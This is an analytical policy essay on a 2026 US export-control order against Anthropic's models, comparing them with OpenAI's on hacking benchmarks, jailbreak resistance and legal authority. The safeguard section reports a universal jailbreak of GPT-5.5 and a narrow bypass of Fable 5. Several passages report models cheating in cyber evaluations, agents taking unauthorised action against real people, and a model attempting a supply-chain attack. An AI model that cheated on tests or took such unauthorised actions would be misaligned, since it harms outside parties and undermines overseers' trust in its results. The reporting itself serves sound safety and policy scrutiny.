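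Nobody can recall an open model, so a review can do good only before release. With a hosted model, officials can correct a mistake in review later by having the developer change a filter or cut off customers. The impossibility of recall therefore supports reviewing open models, which counters the practical defence that such a review achieves little. Exempting open models makes sense as a way to protect competition, or as an admission that foreign developers would ignore the process, but not as a judgement that open models are safer.

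The exemption could also hurt the exempt companies. Some open-model developers told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models with what looks like government approval, and that they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up whose model is approaching the frontier may therefore not know that it is close to the threshold, what officials will ask for, or whom to call. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, so the disadvantage directly affects few of them now but will affect more as they catch up.

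Both inequalities are between large American developers of closed models and everyone else, not between Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies sell closed models and commented on the draft, so since August neither has had an obvious advantage over the other in knowing the rules.

### How far an order can reach

A government can order a company on its territory to switch off a hosted model for customers worldwide, and other countries had no say on 12 June. Axios reported that leaders at the G7 summit the following week talked a lot about "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American AI companies.

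The same order could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, and an American order is even weaker against a foreign developer. The Commerce Department cannot make Moonshot AI in Beijing submit a model for review or wait 30 days before publishing it. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Another source said that the scheme relied on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China did not care about.

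Governments can still restrict who uses a foreign model. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek's products, and several South Korean ministries blocked its service on their computers. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Such measures keep official documents off Chinese servers and can remove an app from a national market, but they do not stop a hacker in the same country from running DeepSeek's published weights at home.

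The United States has considered broader measures. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence, and the NSA and Cairncross's office considered officially warning against using their models. Hoefer described limits on using Chinese models as a separate dispute over access and procurement that was still being negotiated in August.

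Limited reach explains why the administration applied its strictest control to a domestic company, even though that company had safeguards, monitoring and a list of customers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the result could give Chinese open-model companies a "boost". But jurisdiction cannot explain the events of June, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both American companies that host their own models, and the Commerce Department could have sent either one the same letter.

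### Releases since August

If the lack of a rule caused the government to treat Anthropic and OpenAI differently, it should have treated them more alike once it had one. Some of that change came before the August document. By the end of June officials were approving customers for both companies, and on 21 July Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to Forlini (2026). Officials seem to have developed a procedure through practice and written it down afterwards. This is still consistent with inexperience as the explanation, but it suggests that the August document itself changed little. Treatment was also still unequal in July, when GPT-5.6 reached the public while Mythos 5 remained limited to a narrow group.

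OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first major test after the framework. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the rollout began on 3 September and that OpenAI said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. An official had said in June that any model at the level of Mythos had to go through the administration, and by that standard Astra should have faced a review. Such a review would produce a phased rollout, but a cautious company might also choose one unprompted. At the end of September, OpenAI delayed another model because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026). *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.1. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether officials requested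 a delay or the company chose it.

Google's Gemini 4 models followed in October and November. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the general public and opened Mythos 5.2 to organisations that apply for access. It had divided access between two products in the same way before the June order. No similar order is publicly known to have followed any of these releases. This is what the explanation predicts, and it counts somewhat against the idea that officials were determined to hold Anthropic back. But either better relations between Anthropic and the White House or stronger safeguards would have produced the same result.

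A better test would compare how many days each model spent under review and how many proposed partners officials rejected. If Anthropic's figures were consistently higher than OpenAI's for models with similar results on the classified benchmark, missing rules would no longer be enough to explain the difference. The government has these figures and has withheld the messages that would reveal some of them.

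The framework may also leave the original problem unsolved. Hoefer called it "a pre-release cooperation mechanism", and none of its reported terms cover a model that is already on sale when someone finds a way round its safeguards, as Fable 5 was. If GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 were the subject of a report like Amazon's, officials would again have to choose between a request and an export order, with no published rule to guide them.

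## Were the models equally dangerous?

The main objection to the June order is that OpenAI's models were about as dangerous as Anthropic's. People who say this usually mean that the models were about equally good at hacking once testers had switched off their safeguards. But the danger also depends on how much of that skill users can get at by bypassing the safeguards, and on how many people can try. A very skilled model with good safeguards may help fewer criminals than a weaker model that anybody can jailbreak.

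The table compares four models on all three points. It shows Anthropic's models before 12 June and GPT-5.5-Cyber after its update on 22 June. The percentages come from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, and ExploitGym, which tests whether it can turn known flaws into working exploits.

| Model | Skill at hacking | What a user could get past the safeguards | Who could use it |
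|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | CyberGym 83.8% | Little to get past, because Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity safeguards | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | One narrow bypass, reported by Amazon; no known universal jailbreak | The general public |
| GPT-5.5 | CyberGym 81.8%, ExploitGym 25.95% | A universal jailbreak for hacking requests; nobody outside OpenAI confirmed the repair | Paying ChatGPT users and developers |
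| GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym 85.6%, ExploitGym 39.5% | Refuses less by design | Verified defenders |

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The best public evidence on the models' hacking skill comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), because it has tested both companies' models on the same tasks. Those tests covered GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. AISI's blog lists no separate evaluation of hacking skill for Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5-Cyber.

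Some of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve hidden text, the flag. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty. The advanced ones include attacking encryption, writing exploits for memory flaws and working out what disguised malware does. On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both did much better than GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%).

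A single model's score can shift by more than that gap. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, more than four points above the later figure.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

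Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. GPT-5.5 later finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, with a similar average. The next best model in April, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

In May AISI published results for a later saved version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The same post gives GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as 3 of 10 instead of 2, without explaining the change.

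### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview's lead of three successes to two is no evidence of a difference between the models, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The two models together succeeded in five of 20 attempts. The p-value is the probability that, if both had the same chance of finishing the range, those five successes would be divided at least as unevenly as three and two. Five successes cannot be divided more evenly than that, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible.

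The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's six successes and GPT-5.5's originally reported two make eight successes in 20 attempts. There are 125,970 ways to choose which eight attempts succeed, and in 21,390 of them one model gets at least six of the successes. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.17, meaning that two equally skilled models would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six. If GPT-5.5 succeeded three times, as AISI later reported, the p-value rises to about 0.37. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real, and Mythos Preview would have needed eight successes against GPT-5.5's two to reach that.

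The evidence from Cooling Tower is no stronger. Other models completed it in none of their ten attempts, and the difference between three successes and none has a p-value of about 0.21.

These figures do not show that the models were equal either, because ten attempts are usually too few to detect even a large difference. If one model's true success rate on the range were 60% and the other's 20%, testers would need roughly 27 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AISI's results are therefore compatible both with equal skill and with Mythos Preview being three times as likely to finish the range.

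The capture-the-flag tasks have a different weakness. They are nearly too easy for the best models, so they cannot show which model is better. AISI's narrow tests include six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

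AISI has also reported that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate skill. Its early cyber ranges had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### CyberGym and the wider evidence on skill

The claim that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber were equals depends mostly on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws previously found in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and writes code meant to crash the program. An attempt counts only if the code crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one.

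GPT-5.5-Cyber led Mythos 5 by 1.8 points, or about 27 flaws. If both models attempted each flaw once, that gap would again have a p-value of about 0.17, though a flaw-by-flaw comparison might be more sensitive. CyberGym therefore gives no good reason to rank either model above the other.

CyberGym is also a poor test of whether the models were equal. On 11 June, the day before the order, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence on Mythos' hacking skill. The review describes CyberGym as essentially saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to the realistic maximum. About 5% of the flaws have descriptions too vague to work from. The instructions also don't make clear that the model must use the flaw described, and Anthropic found that leading models cause some crash more than 95% of the time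 when any flaw will do. The last few points of a score may therefore depend as much on how a model interprets the instructions as on how well it hacks.

OpenAI's own results show that CyberGym can understate the difference between models. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by only 3.8 points on CyberGym, but by 13.55 points on ExploitGym (39.5% against 25.95%). Some of that larger gain might come from refusing fewer requests. The Decoder reproduces OpenAI's comparison, which includes a Mythos 5 score for CyberGym but not for the two harder benchmarks. The claim that OpenAI had matched Mythos 5 in June therefore depends on CyberGym, the test least able to reveal a difference.

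Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The uncertainty is large, with 90% confidence intervals of three to 13 months for Mythos Preview and one to five months for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI still concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, and that Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which resembles AISI's ranges, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview completed 29.2%.

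The review also explains why many people thought the two companies were level in the spring. Some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, but members of Project Glasswing received a stronger version.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws, which is a different skill from exploiting them. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the project came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

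This difference matters for judging the June order because Amazon's bypass mainly got Fable 5 to find flaws, and Anthropic reported that several weaker models found the same ones. Anthropic's clearest lead was in writing exploits. On 12 June, officials therefore had reasonable evidence that Fable 5 had more dangerous skills behind its safeguards than GPT-5.5 did, but much less evidence that the bypass unlocked those skills.

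### Getting past the safeguards

The public evidence made OpenAI's safeguards look worse. After about six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that succeeded on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

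In June, there was no known universal jailbreak of Fable 5, even after 1,000 hours of testing in Anthropic's bug bounty. SecurityWeek reported that independent testers outside the bounty had also found no critical bypass.

The six-hour and 1,000-hour figures measure different things, so they don't show that Fable 5 was over 150 times harder to break. AISI's figure is the time a team of specialists needed to succeed, whereas Anthropic's is the total time that bounty hunters of varying skill spent without success. AISI had made some progress in its brief trial of Fable 5 and might have finished a jailbreak with a few more days. The fair comparison is between results. A government tester had completely bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, and no tester was known to have done that to Fable 5.

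AISI published its finding around the beginning of May, about six weeks before the order against Anthropic. The publication undermines a premise of the security explanation, that officials had a report of failed safeguards at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. American officials could have read about a broader failure in GPT-5.5, which paying customers were already using. No order or public demand to withdraw the model is known to have followed.

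Officials have two reasonable replies. The first is that OpenAI responded to the finding about its model with updates, whereas they say Anthropic declined to act on the finding about its own. The second is that a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 unlocked a model that was weaker at writing exploits. The second reply works only if the difference in skill was large enough to outweigh the difference between a narrow bypass and a universal one, and no official has published that comparison.

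Safeguards matter less for the two restricted models because these models are meant to answer requests that the public versions refuse. OpenAI said its access programme still blocked verified defenders from some activity, including stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

### How many people could try

The two public models were similarly accessible, and cost was not much of an obstacle. CMOtech UK reports that Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. A full attempt at The Last Ones with the older Claude Opus models cost AISI about $85.

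By June, neither company had published how many individual users its restricted model had, so it is unclear whether more people had access to Mythos 5 or GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The number of users matters less for the attacks officials feared most, because a single capable group with access to a model could damage a bank or a power grid. Such a group might gain access through a stolen account at a vetted organisation. Officials could therefore reasonably worry about Mythos 5 even though it had few customers, but the same worry applies to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

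These comparisons don't cover what a model may do without being asked. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services the target relies on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions of this kind more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Both companies' models have this problem, and AISI published these findings only after the June order, so they cannot explain the order.

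### Models released since June

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July. Kimi K3 finished the Last Ones range in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. By then four publicly released closed models had finished the range, the two most reliable in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, so the skill that had made Mythos Preview exceptional in April was no longer rare.

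The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The best American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Equally skilled models would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a million, so this is much stronger evidence than a difference of a few successes in ten attempts.

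Kimi K3 was clearly less skilled, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without supervision. Kimi K3 needed less control than the American models if judged only by skill, but more if judged by its safeguards and availability. The August framework nevertheless excludes open models from review.

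In July, AISI also estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from narrow tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges, on which GLM-5.2 was closer to Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November.

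If that lag continued, an open model would have matched April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns against this kind of projection, because open developers might not repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Still, the estimate shows that withholding a closed model gives defenders only months of extra time.

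GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version of the model that OpenAI limited to about 20 partners in June, now looks less capable than newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new, much harder cyber range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

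*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from AISI's Zero Energy cyber range. The median time and cost of a successful run were 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin also describes the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

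AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the results show the models' skill rather than what a customer could obtain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An earlier assessment by the testing firm Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not break into fully hardened ones. AISI still thinks its results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models reach "Critical", the highest level on the company's cyber risk scale.

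OpenAI strengthened its safeguards over the same months. On its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. But an attacker can keep trying, and a successful jailbreak now gives access to a far more capable model. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra to all paying ChatGPT users within days of its first limited release. A model that could break into a hardened network therefore reached the public faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could not. Even within one company, more capable models did not always face stricter limits. Better safeguards or a government review that satisfied officials might justify this.

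Nobody outside the companies and governments yet knows how Anthropic's current models compare with OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy but has published results only for OpenAI's. If officials restricted either company now, outsiders would know even less than they did in June about whether the other company's model was equally dangerous.

### Biology

There is far less public evidence for comparing the models' skill in biology than in hacking. Hacking is easy to score because testers can see whether a program crashes, and they can safely run the attack in a simulation. They cannot let a model help someone make a pathogen to see whether it works, so they have to rely on indirect measures, such as questions about laboratory methods or predictions about proteins. Publishing the details could also help an attacker.

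OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's capability as "High", while Anthropic judged the remaining risk from Mythos Preview to be low. Because these ratings measure different things, they do not show that OpenAI's model was more dangerous. Anthropic's test on the shells of gene-therapy viruses is more concrete, but it measures only one scientific skill, and a comparison would require running the same test on OpenAI's models.

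The jailbreak results do not show which company had the better safeguards in biology. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 involved hacking requests, so it is not evidence about OpenAI's safeguards there.

Government testers have published little that would help answer this question. In October AISI released two studies on biology, but neither ranks the American companies' models. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other examined whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from a published description. If they can, restricting access to the original tool protects less than it seems to, and controls would need to apply to the general-purpose model that rebuilds it. AISI also cautions that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind applies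 only to hacking.

No American release control of 2026 is publicly known to rest on biological risk alone. GPT-5.6 comes closest, because Quartz listed biology among officials' concerns about it. But officials justified the June order against Anthropic by citing the bypass and Mythos' hacking ability, so any difference in biological risk is unlikely to explain why the government treated the two companies differently.

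## Export-control law and its record with rival products

The Commerce Department had for years sent private letters to individual companies, mostly to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, before it sent one to Anthropic. Receiving such a letter therefore doesn't by itself show that officials have a grudge against a company. Anthropic's letter was unusual because it applied worldwide and no rival AI developer is known to have received a similar one. The law gave officials room to single out one company, and they had previously set different terms for rival makers of encryption software and of AI chips, sometimes for reasons that had little to do with the products.

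### Lists and letters

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. Its main tool is a list that describes items by their technical characteristics, such as a chip's processing speed, and sets out which destinations require a licence. Each entry applies to everyone who sells an item that fits the description, so rivals with equivalent products start with the same licence requirements.

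An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it and takes effect at once. Just Security says these letters are fairly common in the chip trade and often a first step towards a public rule. Officials can use them to stop a shipment before the rule is drafted, and foreign buyers have less time to stockpile. But a rival with the same product may not know about the letter and may keep selling.

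The letters also bypass the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments normally give licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review had preceded the letter to Anthropic and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the letter was based on a phone call from Amazon and said the government had done its own risk assessment, which he attributed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong even before the repair, so it is unclear which assessment Kessler meant.

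Kessler also warned that BIS could restrict the models of any company that ignored the voluntary process in the June executive order. Every developer therefore faces the threat of such a letter, although only one has received it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly comes in private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

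In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added to the export-control list the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of developer. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November. Mayer Brown suggests that officials could instead use 0Y521, a holding category on the list for items the bureau has not yet classified. Once officials had settled on technical parameters, they could add models to that category, and the entry would apply equally to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

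### The authorities in the June letter

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license" before sending either model to any destination or giving any foreign person access to it. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that he explained how to apply but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited two legal authorities.

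One is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which allows BIS to notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick asserted that risk in the letter, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking ability gives the claim some factual basis. But a fear of Chinese and Russian spies does not explain why the rule also shut out Canadians and Britons, including the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models when it lost access. Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

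The other authority is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which provides for controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The section helps the government because it expressly allows interim controls, such as notifying a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology.

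On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated every model against one standard, and whether it would send equivalent letters to other developers. They requested answers by 26 June.

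The two authorities partly make up for each other's limits. Commerce can act under the regulation without a public process, but only for particular countries and uses. The statute can support a wider control but requires that process. Citing both does not obviously give Commerce a power that neither grants alone.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports. The letter covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which applies only when someone releases technology or source code to them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible but thinks it depends on whether officials meant to control the model's weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the model.

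Commerce's legal authority is clearest over the weights, since anyone who has them has the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly. Rozenshtein points out that these may be the researchers the company needs to repair a fault. Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and of approved partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, so some of the first people he exempted were those over whom his authority had been clearest.

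Export controls are harder for the government to apply to customers, who send a prompt and receive an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

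Congress seems to have shared that understanding. In January the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bureau does not currently treat cloud services as exports. The bill's Senate sponsors wrote that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because legislators sometimes legislate to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

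Commerce could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a rival can collect enough answers to train a model with some of the same abilities. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review argues, by analogy to ordinary software, that distillation should not make an answer a release. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

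Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer containing a working exploit might qualify, and it clearly reaches the user. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models, not particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item for which the models were necessary. Most of what Fable 5 wrote had nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all of it, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the few answers that might qualify, which was the point in dispute on 12 June.

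BIS took a more conventional approach in November, when it tried to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power abroad. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. BIS thus regulated a remote service by controlling exports of the hardware behind it, and it published the terms and invited comments. It could not restrict Fable 5's customers this way, because the weights stayed in America and BIS had abandoned the list entry for them.

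### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A customer, not Anthropic, challenged the June letter in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company with some Canadian developers working in Canada, builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models. It sued in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

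MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the 2018 act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, a category that includes books and news and that Congress has exempted from some trade restrictions. Legion sued over losing a product, not over favouritism towards OpenAI.

The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court answered that question, so Commerce can use the same legal theory again. An 18-day control can do serious damage and still end before a judge rules on it.

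Anthropic had stronger reasons than Legion to challenge the letter but also more to lose. It depended on the same officials for permission to restore its models, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. When The Next Web asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working with it.

### Why a disfavoured company has little recourse

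In most fields, a company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if an agency treats it worse than its rival. The agency must produce the record behind its decision, and a court can set the decision aside if the agency treated similar cases differently without a good explanation. In the Pentagon dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California received such a record and called it "slim".

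Congress exempted Commerce's functions under the 2018 export-control act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its requirements for rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). This limits how companies can challenge Commerce's decisions in court. When BIS restricted Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, in 2020 over allegations of forced labour, the company had to argue that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers. That required showing that officials had broken a clear and mandatory limit, and the D.C. Circuit refused the company an injunction in 2022. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court likened this kind of claim to a Hail Mary pass. Legion might therefore have the better reading of "release" and still lose, if a court found Commerce's reading doubtful but not clearly wrong.

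The exemption does not bar constitutional claims, including claims to fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president made it sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Anthropic could have argued similarly that it was entitled to the details of the threat before losing its products. Winning would have given it information and a chance to reply, but not the same treatment as OpenAI. Another possible claim is retaliation for speech, which requires evidence about officials' motives.

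The legal claim that best fits unequal treatment is a "class of one" claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court allowed her to sue on the ground that officials had intentionally treated her differently from people in the same situation, with no rational basis. The same principle binds the federal government through the Fifth Amendment.

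Anthropic would struggle to meet that test. A court would ask whether OpenAI was similar in every respect that mattered, and similar benchmark scores would not be enough. Officials could point to Amazon's report, Fable 5's public release, or Anthropic's response by phone, and any of these might count as a rational basis even if it was a poor reason. The Supreme Court also narrowed the claim in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), a case about public employees. It reasoned that some decisions are discretionary by nature, and that a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of many has not denied that driver equal protection.

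Courts are even more cautious when national security is involved. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that named TikTok, accepting that the app's size, data collection and exposure to Chinese control justified treating it differently from other platforms. Judges do not always defer to the government, as the California ruling against the Pentagon showed. But Legion had sued in Washington, where appeals go to the D.C. Circuit, which later sided with the Pentagon.

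The 2018 act generally keeps licence applications and related information confidential, so a company may not know what terms its rival has received. It would have to prove unequal treatment without seeing officials' file on the rival.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States classed most encryption software as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. Under a 1992 understanding with the software industry, companies could export mass-market programs after a quick review if they used 40-bit keys and one of two ciphers, RC2 or RC4. Both ciphers belonged to one firm, RSA Data Security, and competitors' ciphers with keys of the same length went through a slower process.

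A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough to search even with the computers of the time. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a key used by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days. Companies wanted to sell stronger encryption, and some negotiated their own terms. Lotus, which made the office program Notes, began exporting a version with 64-bit keys in 1996 after agreeing to make 24 bits of each key readable by the NSA. The agency then had to guess only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to guess all 64.

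Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had made no such arrangement. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email whose later versions used 128-bit keys. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charges in January 1996. The investigation burdened Zimmermann but did not recover the copies that had gone abroad.

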